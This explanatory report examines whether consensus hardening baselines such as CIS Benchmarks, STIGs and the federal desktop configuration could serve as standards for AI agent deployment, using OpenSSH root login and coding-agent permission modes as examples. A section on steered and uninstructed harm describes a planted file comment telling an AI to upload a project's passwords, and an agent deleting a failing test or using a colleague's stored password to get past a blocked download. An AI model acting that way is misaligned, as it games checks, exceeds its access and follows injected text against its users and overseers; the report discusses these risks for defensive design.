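# Could Community Hardening Baselines Become the Standard for Safe AI Agent Deployment?

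## What hardening baselines and AI agents are

A hardening baseline is an agreed list of exact settings that reduce the ways someone can attack or misuse a computer system, with a method of checking each setting. Since 2000, volunteers and government agencies have written baselines for operating systems, databases and cloud services. An AI agent is a newer kind of software, in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs. Agents also have settings, some of which determine how much damage an agent can do.

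### Remote login for the administrator

Linux servers have an account named root, which can read, change or delete almost anything on the machine. Administrators usually log in to a server remotely through SSH, an encrypted protocol. In OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, the `PermitRootLogin` setting controls whether root may log in this way. The manual page *sshd_config(5)* lists four values for it. With `yes`, root may log in by any method the server accepts. With `prohibit-password`, root must use a cryptographic key instead of a password. With `forced-commands-only`, root also needs a key and can run only a command fixed in advance, which is useful for remote backups. With `no`, root cannot log in remotely.

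To choose well, an administrator has to know something about password guessing, the firm's backup software and how many colleagues share the root account. There are often hundreds of other settings to choose as well. *National Checklist Program for IT Products* (Quinn and Heiserman, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the work of defining a reasonable set "complicated, arduous, and time-consuming", even for experienced administrators.

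A baseline replaces those separate judgements with one. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, runs volunteer communities that write baselines for individual products, called the CIS Benchmarks. Despite the name, they are not performance tests. Each entry gives a recommended value for a setting, the reason for it, and instructions for checking and applying it. Tenable's *5.1.22 Ensure sshd PermitRootLogin is disabled* reproduces the main points of one such entry, for use with the company's scanning software. The agreed value is `no`, so administrators have to log in under their own names before they take on root's powers, and the server's records show who did what.

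The US Defense Department writes its own baselines, called Security Technical Implementation Guides, or STIGs. The entry for one version of Red Hat's Linux, *RHEL 9 must not permit direct logons to the root account*, requires the same value and includes a command for checking it. The command makes the SSH server list the configuration files it loads and searches them for `PermitRootLogin`. If the value is anything other than `no`, or if the line is missing or disabled, the auditor records a finding, which is a failed check. Two auditors who run the command on the same server will get the same answer, but they might well disagree if asked whether remote administration was adequately secured.

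Searching every file matters because OpenSSH uses the first value it reads for the setting. Red Hat documents a support case in which root could no longer log in after someone applied the CIS Benchmark. On recent versions, changing the value back to `yes` in the main configuration file did not help, because the hardening tool had written its own line in a separate file. The case also shows that people who used to log in as root can no longer do so once the setting is applied.

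### The default, the recommendation and the requirement

A product's default is the setting it has when nobody has changed it. The vendor chooses it. For `PermitRootLogin`, OpenSSH's developers chose `prohibit-password`. Quinn and Heiserman explain that vendors may ship a product with its restrictive settings off so that it works for as many users, and alongside as many other products, as possible. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, used to ship an OpenSSH package that let root log in with a password. It changed this default for new installations because root is a very common target for password guessing, and warned that the change might break systems whose owners relied on the old behaviour.

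The community recommends `no`, which is stricter than the default, but the recommendation is not binding by itself. Quinn and Heiserman treat any published baseline as a starting point that each organisation should test and adapt, with a written justification for every departure. A company whose backup software logs in as root could use `forced-commands-only`, record why, and accept the risk. Quinn and Heiserman also warn civilian agencies against copying military baselines wholesale. Armed forces can tolerate stricter settings because they can standardise their hardware and software. For everyone else, those settings are closer to a "high-water mark" than a baseline.

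A required setting is one that a customer, a contract or a law obliges an organisation to use. The obligation can change even when the recommended value does not. In May 2026, Quinn and Heiserman wrote that US federal agencies must use baselines from NIST's national collection where they exist, and quoted the procurement rule that required this. In June, NIST added a note to their guide explaining that the version of the procurement rules then in force omitted that clause and that a final rule was still under review. The recommended values had not changed, but it had become less certain whether procurement officers had to demand them.

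So a single setting can have a default of `prohibit-password`, a recommended value of `no`, and a required value that depends on who owns the server and what agreements they have signed. People arguing about "secure defaults" often misunderstand each other because some mean what the vendor ships and others mean what the auditor expects.

### Exact values and general goals

A baseline specifies the settings for one product, while a control framework lists security goals and practices for any system and leaves the settings open. CIS publishes both, so they are easy to confuse. The CIS Controls are eighteen general practices, whereas CIS describes its Benchmarks as guidelines for hardening specific products. Control 4 recommends secure configuration for laptops, servers and other equipment. It does not specify a value for `PermitRootLogin`, and could not sensibly do so, since many of the systems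 it covers have no such setting.

Auditors can use the two kinds of document together. In SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of controls, control IA-2 covers identifying and authenticating users. Tenable lists IA-2 beside the CIS entry on root login, so an auditor who finds `PermitRootLogin no` has a piece of evidence for IA-2. With IA-2 alone, the auditor would have to work out what counts as meeting it.

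CIS and NIST have begun their public work on AI agents at the level of goals. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) interprets the CIS Controls for systems that plan and call tools. NIST is developing overlays, which select and adapt SP 800-53 controls for one kind of system, and two of its five proposed cases are single agents and groups of agents. The project is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US executive departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term.

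### One task through an agent

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives an official definition of an agent. An agent can interact with an environment, receive information and act autonomously towards a specified goal. It typically consists of at least one generative model and the "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. Engineers often call that software the harness.

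Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to run a project's tests and fix any failures. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools for reading files, editing them, and running commands. The model can only produce text and can't act on the computer directly, so it produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run the command `npm test`. The harness checks the call against its rules, then runs it, prompts the programmer for approval, or blocks it. If the command runs, the harness returns the output to the model, showing that one test failed and which file it is in. The model then produces another tool call to open that file. This loop continues until the model produces an answer with no tool call.

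Tools can also come from outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, which a company can use to give an agent access to its mailbox, customer database or bug tracker. Each connection adds to what the agent can do and to the material it reads.

The harness is ordinary software with configurable settings, like OpenSSH. The most prominent is the permission mode, which determines which actions run immediately, which need a person's approval and which the harness blocks. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described six modes.

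| Mode | What runs without a person's approval |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| `acceptEdits` | Reading, editing files, and common file commands |
| `plan` | Reading, plus commands that a second model approves, where that check is available |
| `auto` | Everything, subject to background checks by a second model |
| `dontAsk` | Only tools approved in advance; the harness refuses the rest |
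| `bypassPermissions` | Everything, with a few exceptions |

For the testing task, one of Anthropic's examples combines `dontAsk` with two permitted tools, the command `npm test` and the file reader. An agent with that configuration can run the tests and report on them, but it can't repair anything because the harness blocks edits. The restriction is as exact as `PermitRootLogin no`, and an auditor can look it up the same way.

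An approved command can still do damage. For example, `npm test` starts whatever program the project's developers wrote, and that program may delete files or contact a distant server. The second safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent can reach. According to Anthropic, permission modes determine whether the agent asks before an action, and the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs.

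Organisations can set some of this centrally. An administrator who sets `permissions.disableAutoMode` to `"disable"` in Claude Code's managed settings removes `auto` mode for everyone. Otherwise the vendor's default applies, and that default has changed quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as an option that developers had to switch on. By September 2026 it was the starting mode in terminal sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still began in Manual. By November, Anthropic had made it the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law. The settings file still calls Manual mode `default`, although most users no longer start in it. Anyone who writes a rule about "the default mode" will have to specify whether they mean Manual or the mode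 in which sessions start.

Debian's change to root login made a default stricter, while Anthropic's change had a model handle most approvals instead of a person. That doesn't necessarily make the agent more dangerous, because people who face many prompts in a row may stop reading them. Anthropic lists reducing prompt fatigue as one use of `auto` mode, but also warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

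No configuration setting can make a model recognise a fraudulent instruction or notice that a command will wipe the wrong folder. Training and written instructions shape how a model tends to behave, but they do not determine what it will do in a given case. Instructions in the conversation do not control the harness. Anthropic notes, for example, that asking Claude in chat to change its permission mode does not work. The `auto` mode involves both a harness setting and a model's judgement. An auditor can confirm that the mode is on and which model does the reviewing, but cannot tell from the setting whether that model will block the right command.

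### Steered and uninstructed harm

An outsider can steer an agent into doing harm, usually through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent will read to make it follow the outsider's instructions. In the testing example, a stranger might have contributed a file with a comment telling any AI system that opens it to upload the project's passwords to an address. The programmer's request and the stranger's comment both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which has authority. Anthropic designed the reviewing model in `auto` mode to block, among other things, actions that appear "driven by hostile content Claude read".

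An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. If it is told to make the tests pass, it might delete the failing test. If the harness blocks a download, it might find a colleague's stored password and use it to fetch the file another way. NIST, NSA and CISA call an action "uninstructed" when neither the agent's operator nor an adversarial source directed it. They call it a control incident when significant uninstructed actions compromise the limits an operator has set. Deleting the test might only be a nuisance, but using the colleague's password fits that definition well.

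Some restrictions work against both kinds of harm. If the sandbox blocks unknown network addresses, the agent can't send the passwords there, whether a stranger's comment or the model's own reasoning led to the attempt. Other restrictions help with only one. Keeping an agent away from web pages and emails written by strangers reduces its exposure to injected text but doesn't stop it from taking a bad shortcut unprompted. Older baselines did not have to deal with this second kind of harm, because software like OpenSSH does not try to get around a setting that blocks a task.

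### The question

Could an open process agree on default restrictions for AI agents that vendors ship, buyers demand and auditors test?

"Open" means that people outside the vendor can draft, test and object, as they can with a CIS Benchmark. The three verbs set different requirements, so the answer may be yes for one and no for another. For example, CIS and the Defense Department agree that root login should be set to `no`, and auditors can test for it with one command, but OpenSSH still ships with `prohibit-password`. Buyers and auditors could likewise accept a baseline for agents while the defaults for new users stay the same. Requiring a test also limits what the restrictions can cover, because an auditor can read a value from a harness or a sandbox but not from a model's judgement. The format can cover AI systems, at least officially, since Quinn and Heiserman include them, along with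 their hardware and software, among the products for which people should write such lists.

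## How a consensus baseline is written, checked and revised

### Agency guides and a new nonprofit

The US National Security Agency (NSA) began writing hardening guides because it could not visit everyone who wanted its help. In the mid-1990s, requests from military and civilian agencies began to exceed what its network security advisory team could handle. In 1997 the team put its advice on Windows NT, Microsoft Exchange and Lotus Notes into guides administrators could follow on their own. Trent Pitsenbarger gives this history in *IAnewsletter* (2002), IATAC's US defence quarterly on information security, and counts 34 guides on NSA's website by autumn 2002. In *20 Years of Creating Confidence in the Connected World*, published by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), Tony Sager, who ran the NSA team and later moved to CIS, calls the NSA guides and the Defense Department's STIGs "a sort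 of spiritual ancestor" of the CIS Benchmarks.

CIS grew out of meetings between business and government in 2000. In August, a small group met at the Cosmos Club in Washington to discuss a run of cyberattacks, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Celebrating 20 Years of Cybersecurity*. In September, executives from Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Boeing went to the White House and agreed to work on minimum standards for companies that connect to the internet. Sullivan (2000) reported in *White House hosts Net security summit* that most of them had little interest in rules controlled by government. They heard about a private model at Visa, which was about to impose its own security requirements on 21,000 merchants. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, proposed a permanent body to set such standards more broadly and had already named it the Center for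 Internet Security.

CIS started work that autumn. An early profile in Datamation mentions five founding partners and names four: an association of information systems auditors (ISACA), the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a body that certifies security professionals, and SANS. Auditors and accountants check things for a living, and CIS planned from the start to publish a scoring tool with each list. Datamation credits First Union, a bank and CIS member, with pioneering that approach in the late 1990s.

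Operating system makers had to stay out at first. Paller told Lemos (2000), in *Group crafts rating system for server security*, that early members feared vendors might "hijack the process". CIS wrote its first benchmark for Solaris, the operating system on Sun Microsystems' servers. CIS's timeline dates it to 2000, but Frank (2000), in *Security group benchmarking Solaris*, reported that it was still unreleased in late November, and Mosquera (2001), in *Group Unveils Solaris Security Standards*, reported its release on 2 July 2001. The later date is probably right for the public version. Sun eventually agreed to support customers who made the recommended changes, which an article from USENIX, the computing association, called unusual. Sun's support mattered because administrators who harden a system against the vendor's wishes may get no help when something breaks.

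### Why the Windows 2000 guides merged

By early 2002 an administrator could get advice on securing Windows 2000 from NSA, NIST, SANS, Microsoft and several others. Paller and Clint Kreitner, CIS's chief executive, wrote in the IATAC newsletter that the guides "conflicted in small ways", which left people who consulted more than one unsure what to do. On 17 July 2002, NSA, NIST, the General Services Administration (GSA), an FBI centre, SANS, CIS and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes the STIGs, announced a common set of settings for Windows 2000 Professional workstations. Work had begun only about three months earlier, in April, according to Route Fifty's *Public-private team agrees on Windows security benchmark* (2002).

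They agreed so fast mainly because their settings already differed little. Sager and his NSA colleague Brian Henderson wrote in the same newsletter that the common settings were "essentially identical" to NSA's earlier guide. In their experience, qualified teams that work separately on one product usually reach similar conclusions, because they study the same vulnerabilities and the product offers a limited number of ways to block them. NIST had also based its own templates on NSA's before it led the talks on a common version. John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner called the exercise "just kind of a sanding off of the slight differences" in Nextgov's May 2002 article *Team tackles Windows 2000 security*.

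Removing small differences was still useful. Sager and Henderson expected the agencies to share the work of maintaining one list, and hoped a larger audience would make it worthwhile for companies to sell training and tools. They also argued that the military depended on the security of everyone else's networks. Politics helped too. John Gilligan, the Air Force's chief information officer, called the agreement "a post-Sept. 11 phenomenon" and told Route Fifty that he would not have believed it possible a year earlier. He also intended to require the settings in Air Force purchases, which gave vendors a commercial reason to pay attention even before any federal mandate.

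This time Microsoft contributed technical comments and advice, according to NIST. Nextgov reported that CIS was preparing to send the company a final draft in May and hoped for an answer within a week. Sean Finnegan of Microsoft would not commit to a date because different people in the company had to vet the text.

NIST published a version of the baseline with extra settings so that people could keep using the Netscape browser, and told readers to expect local changes. The baseline did not change the default installation. In Computerworld's *A template for Win 2K security* (2002), a reporter who took the SANS training course asked why the product did not ship with these settings if even Microsoft accepted them as the bare minimum.

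Windows 2000 was a favourable case because it was a single product with a fixed set of settings and several tested guides. Two years later, a White House document on federal technology described reaching consensus on minimum benchmarks in general as "complex and time consuming". Whether an agent baseline could be ready in three months depends partly on how closely the existing guides for agents already agree.

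### From draft to publication

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) now runs the work through WorkBench, a website where anyone can join the community for a product. *The CIS Benchmarks Community Consensus Process*, published by CIS, and an article by one of its product managers, LaVada (2024), in *Security Via Consensus*, describe much the same steps.

The first step is to fix the scope. The benchmark for Tencent's enterprise cloud, for example, covers only certain services and concentrates on settings that are "fundamental, testable, and architecture-agnostic". A few subject-matter experts then write and test working drafts. Once a draft is complete, CIS announces it and invites others to try it on their own systems and comment. Participants file each proposed change or objection as a ticket and debate it in discussion threads. The CIS employee who leads the community reviews the comments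 with the experts, and they revise the draft. CIS then makes a final call for participation, which lasts about two weeks on average. The lead and the experts address any further comments, and CIS publishes the benchmark.

Publication depends on consensus, but neither description includes a vote, a quorum or an appeal. The decision seems to rest with the CIS lead and the experts, who judge when they have answered the objections well enough. This process is workable for a dispute about a timeout value, but it would be harder to use if a vendor and its customers disagreed about whether a profitable feature should be off.

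The communities include security specialists, technical writers, vendors and paying CIS members, and some are small. The Center for Internet Security's *CIS Benchmarks July 2026 Update* (2026) names five contributors to a revision of the Microsoft SQL Server 2022 benchmark that dealt with 32 tickets. The same bulletin asks for contributors on Amazon Web Services, Cisco, NGINX and Palo Alto Networks products, all of which are widely used. The Center's *CIS Benchmarks June 2026 Update* (2026) thanks a single author for one of the macOS benchmarks. The Microsoft 365 group was more active and met every two weeks. An open process lets outsiders object to a draft, but it still depends on people taking part and testing it.

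Vendors often take part, and the fear that kept them out in 2000 has largely faded. Staff at Tencent created the benchmark for its enterprise cloud, according to the Center for Internet Security's *CIS Benchmarks April 2026 Update* (2026), and in June CIS thanked teams from Cockroach Labs and OceanBase for their work on new benchmarks for their own databases. Vendor staff know best what each setting does, but they are also drafting the standard by which customers will judge their product, so outsiders need to review the draft rigorously.

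Paid membership supports documents that anyone can read for free. In 2002 individuals could use the benchmarks and scoring tools without paying, but an organisation had to join CIS, for $2,000 and up according to Government Technology, before it could distribute the tools internally. GSA bought the rights for the entire federal government, including contractors. Today CIS gives away the PDFs for non-commercial use and reserves Word, Excel and machine-readable versions for members of its SecureSuite programme. A small firm can therefore read every rule but may have to pay for a machine-readable version, or convert the PDF itself, before a scanner can use the rules. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, has made the conversion easier with a free program described in PyPI's *CIS Benchmark CLI*. The program requires only a free WorkBench account and can search more than 1,300 benchmarks,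 far more than the hundred or so that CIS usually advertises.

### The parts of an entry

The rule on root login shows what the volunteers have to agree on. The table follows the CIS entry in Tenable's *5.2.20 Ensure sshd PermitRootLogin is disabled* and adds the usual check and side effects.

| Part | Content for root login |
|---|---|
| Title | Ensure sshd PermitRootLogin is disabled |
| Profile | Level 1 |
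| Description | The setting controls whether root can log in over SSH |
| Rationale | Administrators log in under their own names, which leaves an audit trail |
| Impact | People and scripts that log in remotely as root lose access |
| Audit | Have the SSH server print the settings in force and look for `permitrootlogin no` |
| Remediation | Add `PermitRootLogin no` to the configuration file, above any conditional sections |
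| Default value | `prohibit-password` |
| Mapping | The related controls in SP 800-53 and the CIS Controls |

The profile indicates how much inconvenience to expect. LaVada describes Level 1 as basic recommendations that should not noticeably affect performance, and Level 2 as further protection for places where security matters most, even if the system works less well. Some benchmarks also have a STIG profile for organisations that must satisfy the Defense Department. With levels, a community doesn't have to find one value that suits both a small web shop and a bank. Baselines for agents would probably need levels too, since a developer experimenting on a spare laptop and a hospital connecting an agent to patient records can't reasonably share every setting.

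Each part of a rule can be wrong on its own. In Tenable's *5.2.9 Ensure SSH root login is disabled*, another copy of the rule, the description gives the default as `no`, while the default-value field gives `without-password`, an older name for `prohibit-password`. The description in the 5.2.20 copy has the right default. A longer-lasting error appears in both copies and in two more that Tenable reproduces, which justify banning root logins on the grounds that it limits the opportunity for "non-repudiation". Non-repudiation means that people cannot deny what they did, which is what named accounts are supposed to achieve, so the intended word must have been "repudiation". Evidently communities copy text from one benchmark to the next, and reviewers who check the command carefully may skim the prose around it.

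The mapping involves judgement as well. The 5.2.9 copy links the rule to AC-2(9), the SP 800-53 control on shared accounts, while the newer entry described earlier links it to IA-2, on identifying users. Both make sense, but when a company moves to a new edition, an unchanged setting may now count as evidence for a different control.

The audit procedure needs the most care, because it determines who passes. STIG Viewer's *V-270717* (2026) reproduces a Defense Department entry for Ubuntu 24.04, a version of Linux, that covers two other SSH settings. One allows logins with an empty password, and the other lets users change environment variables as they log in. The auditor searches the main SSH configuration file for both settings and records a finding if either has a value other than `no`, if the lines are disabled, if both are missing or if the results conflict. OpenSSH already defaults to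 `no` for both, so a server with neither line is safe but still fails. That strictness may be justified, because an explicit line protects the owner if the default changes.

The same check can also miss a real problem, because it searches only the main file and a `yes` in another configuration file could take effect instead. The wording is unclear about what to do when only one of the two lines is missing.

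### How a scanner runs the check

A person can perhaps check one server against a PDF in an afternoon, but organisations with thousands of machines use scanners, which require machine-readable rules. Two standard formats hold these rules. XCCDF, the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format, holds the checklist, including the titles, explanations, profiles and an identifier for each rule. OVAL, the Open Vulnerability and Assessment Language, holds the technical test. An XCCDF rule points to the OVAL definition that the scanner should run.

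A simple OVAL definition for root login specifies a file to read, a pattern that finds the `PermitRootLogin` line, and the expected value, `no`. The author also has to specify the result if the line is missing. The scanner loads the checklist, selects the rules in the chosen profile, collects the data for each test and compares it with the expected value. A rule normally passes if the values match and fails if they don't. XCCDF has other results for rules that don't apply to the machine, errors, and rules that the scanner didn't check. In an example from MITRE's documentation, a single command uses OpenSCAP, an open-source scanner, to check a Linux server against all the Level 1 rules.

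Because the formats are public, a buyer can change scanners without rewriting the rules, and two companies can compare their tools on the same file. A rule can also come with a script that applies the fix. Datadog, a monitoring company, reproduces a script for root login that deletes existing `PermitRootLogin` lines from the configuration and uses the separate hardening file from the Red Hat support case. Automation can apply such a change to a thousand servers in a few minutes, which could break backups on servers where they depend on root login.

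Each automated check is software that someone must maintain. In spring 2026, CIS reissued its Windows 11 Enterprise and Apache Tomcat 9 benchmarks solely to resolve problems with its own scanning tools. In the same batch, it added new automated checks to the Microsoft 365 benchmark, along with a script for one section. An agent baseline would need comparable tests for each harness, and vendors would have to expose their settings in a stable form that a scanner can read.

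### Ninety percent secure

Scanners usually reduce the results to a percentage:

score = rules passed ÷ rules scored × 100

The denominator leaves out rules that are not scored. Diligent, a compliance software company, explains that CIS entries can be "scored" or "not scored", and that failing a "not scored" entry does not lower the result. A machine can therefore reach 100% even if nobody has checked the settings that need manual review.

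Suppose a short SSH baseline has ten scored rules, and a scanner checks two servers.

| Rule | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Root cannot log in | Pass | Pass |
| Empty passwords do not work | **Fail** | Pass |
| Users cannot change environment variables at login | Pass | Pass |
| Only administrators can edit the configuration | Pass | Pass |
| The server limits password attempts per connection | Pass | Pass |
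| The server records logins | Pass | Pass |
| The server does not forward graphical windows | Pass | Pass |
| The server closes idle sessions | Pass | **Fail** |
| The server closes slow login attempts quickly | Pass | **Fail** |
| The server shows a legal warning | Pass | **Fail** |
| **Score** | **90%** | **70%** |

Suppose each server has an administrator account with no password. On server A, anyone who guesses the account's name can log in and take over the machine. Server B blocks that login, and its three failures are mostly minor housekeeping problems. An executive who looked only at the percentages would send the technicians to fix server B.

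Weighting the rules helps somewhat. If the empty-password rule is worth ten points and the other nine rules are worth one point each, server A scores 9 out of 19, or 47%, and server B scores 16 out of 19, or 84%. XCCDF allows such weights, and also an all-or-nothing score that credits a machine only if it passes every applicable rule. But the community would also have to agree on the weights, and the right weight depends on the machine. For example, the empty-password rule matters much less on a server where every account has a strong password.

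Before CIS had published anything, a security researcher who went by the name Weld Pond told Lemos in December 2000 that even a server rated 9 out of 10 could fall quickly to an attacker who knew its single flaw. He still liked the idea of showing people how many holes they had plugged, since most had no way to check. The appeal of a score was clear later, when the Computerworld reporter's laptop went from 1.4 out of 10 with a fresh copy of Windows 2000 to 9.4 after the patches and the template were applied. The instructor had to remind the class that 9.4 meant the machine had nearly reached the minimum.

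A contributor to the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2002) raised a different problem, that the Windows 2000 tool could not distinguish services nobody uses from services someone needs. Turning off unused services is good practice, but a needed service is not insecure merely because it is on. A low score can therefore reflect a machine's job as much as its owner's carelessness. The percentage would be just as misleading for an agent, since one that passes nine rules on logging and file access but runs in `bypassPermissions` mode would also score 90%.

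### How often the lists change

While CIS was finishing the Solaris benchmark, security managers told Computerworld that the reference point for any such list was "a constantly shifting target", a remark Smith quoted on Linux.com. CIS's monthly bulletins list the benchmarks released in the previous month, so they can be used to measure how well the communities keep up.

The Center for Internet Security's *CIS Benchmarks July 2025 Update* (2025) lists version 4.0.0 of the benchmark for Windows Server 2019, and the June 2026 bulletin, eleven months later, lists version 5.0.0. In the new version, the community added two settings, updated eleven and removed fourteen, more than seven years after Microsoft released the product in 2018. A mature baseline needs some rules removed because those that no longer do anything still take time to check.

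Microsoft 365 changes continuously, and its benchmark is revised frequently. Version 6.0.1 came out in March 2026 and version 7.0.0 in May, but 6.0.1 mostly fixed the automated checks, so major editions are more than two months apart. Version 7.0.0 had 22 new recommendations, 68 updates and a dozen recommendations that CIS moved from its benchmark for Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run applications across groups of servers, gives a better measure of delay. Its developers released version 1.35 in December 2025, and CIS listed a benchmark for it about five months later, among its May 2026 releases. The developers maintain each version for roughly fourteen months, so a company that upgrades at once may spend a third of that time without a matching benchmark. The delay was similar for SUSE's version 16 of Linux, which SUSE released in November 2025 and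 which got its first benchmark in March 2026.

A five-month delay does little harm when most settings carry over from the previous version, as they usually do with operating systems. But it would be a long wait for Claude Code, given how quickly its starting mode has changed. Shortening the two-week final review would not help much, because most of the time presumably goes on finding volunteers, testing each setting and building the automated checks.

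Publishers also have to retire old lists. The only change in CIS's last release of one Amazon Linux 2 benchmark was a notice that the benchmark had reached its end of life and that users should move to another system. NIST was slower to retire *Systems Administration Guidance for Securing Windows 2000 Professional System* (Souppaya, Harris and colleagues, 2002). Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 2000 in 2010, and NIST withdrew the guide in August 2018.

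## How voluntary baselines became requirements

The Windows 2000 settings that CIS and the federal agencies agreed on in 2002 were voluntary. Baselines became obligations when they were adopted by organisations with power over others, such as government departments that buy software in bulk, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, and the card companies that set the terms for taking card payments. State legislatures have tried a milder method, giving firms some protection in court if they follow a recognised standard. Only some of these bodies demanded exact settings, and the federal government had great trouble getting its own settings applied.

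### The Air Force orders a standard desktop

In November 2004 John Gilligan, the Air Force's chief information officer, announced a multi-year, $509 million agreement with Microsoft, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft pact with Air Force could be model for DOD* (2004). The agreement replaced 38 software contracts and nine support contracts with two, and was to give the Air Force three standard configurations with strict security policies, according to SC Media's *Air Force consolidates Microsoft contracts to improve security*. All 525,000 Air Force personnel had to use the standard settings to get network access, a policy that SC Media's *How to cut patchwork and save a cool 100m* calls "comply or do not connect". Gilligan had leverage over Microsoft because it wanted the contract, and over his colleagues because they needed network access to do their jobs.

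Gilligan told Route Fifty that security was probably the main reason for the deal. The Air Force had many desktop configurations, and patching them all took months of partly manual work. One SC Media account put the number of configurations in the hundreds, and the other put it in the thousands. With a few standard configurations, a central team could patch every computer at once. About 50,000 people were then looking after networks, servers and desktops, and Gilligan hoped to free some of them for other tasks, according to the U.S. Air Force's *New agreement will strengthen network security*.

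Gilligan also expected to save more than $100 million over six years. Much of that expected saving probably came from merging 47 contracts, which the Air Force could have done without changing any security settings. The rollout was slow. Wicke (2006) reported in *Desktop configuration approaches ACC network users* that one command was still working through its 68,000 Windows computers eighteen months after the deal and hoped to finish by the end of the year.

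A smaller Energy Department contract, signed in September 2003, came closer to changing what a vendor ships. It required Oracle to deliver its database server in a secure configuration developed by CIS. Oracle offered the same configuration to other customers as an option, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, Dell Snag Air Force Deal*. Customers who did not ask for it presumably still got the ordinary defaults.

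### One desktop for the whole government

In March 2007 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, extended the Air Force's approach to the rest of the government. OMB's *Implementation of Commonly Accepted Security Configurations for Windows Operating Systems* (Johnson, 2007) directed agencies to adopt common settings for Windows XP and Vista. NIST derived these settings, called the Federal Desktop Core Configuration (FDCC), from those the Air Force had developed with NSA, DISA and others.

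Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later examined how 24 major agencies had responded. According to GAO's *Information Security* (2010), the first full version had 674 settings, such as password length and who could install software. Agencies had to apply them to all ordinary desktops and laptops, including those contractors ran for the government, but not to servers. They also had to buy a NIST-validated scanner, get approval for every deviation, and make suppliers certify that their products worked with the settings in place.

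The timetable was unrealistic. OMB wanted implementation plans by 1 May 2007, but NIST did not publish a trial version of the settings until July. That month, *Establishment of Windows XP and VISTA Virtual Machine and Procedures* (Evans, 2007) announced ready-made virtual machines on which agencies could test the settings, and repeated the deadline of 1 February 2008. Only one scanner passed validation in time for agencies to report their results. NIST released version 1.0 of the settings in June 2008, four months after the deadline. At OMB's request, it dropped 40 settings that had been in the trial version, partly because agencies had found them hard to apply.

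By September 2009 none of the 24 agencies had applied every setting to every computer that the order covered.

| What GAO looked for | Agencies, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| All FDCC settings on all applicable computers | 0 |
| The agency's own reduced set on all applicable computers | 11 |
| Full documentation of deviations | 19 |
| A policy for having a designated official approve deviations | 16 |
| A validated scanner, bought and deployed | 15 |
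| The required language in contracts | 8 |

Twenty-three agencies gave GAO lists of their deviations, and every list included settings weaker than the federal ones. Eight agencies had fewer than ten of these, but three had between 76 and 130, or up to about a fifth of the baseline. The most common deviation, at 21 agencies, involved a setting that limited Windows to encryption methods that met the government's own standard. When nearly every agency departs from the same rule, the problem may be the rule or the software that agencies have to run, and a central record of exceptions lets the publisher see such a pattern.

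Agencies gave practical reasons for their deviations. Some settings broke custom programs or network printing, and others blocked legitimate government websites. Agencies could struggle to identify which of several hundred settings had caused a problem. Those that tested first and introduced the settings in stages had less disruption. One agency skipped testing, had problems, and had to change its approach.

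OMB had also left the rules on exceptions unclear. Its officials told GAO that full compliance meant no deviations, although they allowed agencies to document them. One agency concluded that it could have no deviations, while others thought that applying 85 to 95 percent of the settings was enough. Many agencies approved deviations one at a time and never considered them together. GAO pointed out that short passwords, network access for several users and an active wireless connection are more dangerous in combination. Treasury officials counted the bureaus' deviations every month but did not track or evaluate them, according to the Treasury inspector general's report *Treasury's Federal Desktop Core Configuration Deviation Tracking Process Is Inadequate*.

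Agencies' own reports were unreliable, sometimes overstating compliance and sometimes understating it. Route Fifty's *The struggle to conform* (2008) listed the Interior Department as on track. In summer 2009 Interior's inspector general tested its computers and found average compliance of 68 percent, along with 323 deviations that nobody had documented and approved as department policy required. But when the General Services Administration scanned computers at three other agencies, it found that all three had implemented more of the policy than they had reported. Agencies also scanned at intervals ranging from weekly to yearly, and some scanned only test machines.

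The benefits are harder to establish. Officials at two agencies credited the settings with protecting their computers from recent malicious software, and ten agencies reported better security or greater awareness of it. One official expected to save $10 million to $15 million a year, but the savings would come from power settings that put idle computers to sleep. GAO found that neither OMB nor the agencies had developed measures of reduced risk or cost. A critic in Nextgov's *Standardizing & Improving Security* (2008) had predicted "tiny security impacts" and "enormous unfunded costs". Without measurements, nobody can say whether the security impacts were tiny. Some agencies did lack funding and had to take money from other projects, but the few cost estimates that GAO obtained ranged from tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is modest for a federal department.

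GAO asked OMB to set realistic deadlines for the next version and to say whether deviations could be permanent. NIST published the successor, the United States Government Configuration Baseline, for Windows 7 in 2010. myctrl.tools' *CM-6* reproduces SP 800-53 guidance that still mentions the baseline as an example of a common secure configuration.

### Official lists and cloud certification

Five years before the desktop order, Congress passed the Cyber Security Research and Development Act of 2002, which required NIST to "develop, and revise as necessary, a checklist" of settings for systems likely to become widely used in government. The act stated that agencies did not have to choose the recommended settings, but they did have to explain in their security plans how they had considered the checklist. The Federal Information Security Management Act, passed the same year, required agencies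 to set minimum configurations for their systems and comply with them, but let each agency decide what those configurations were.

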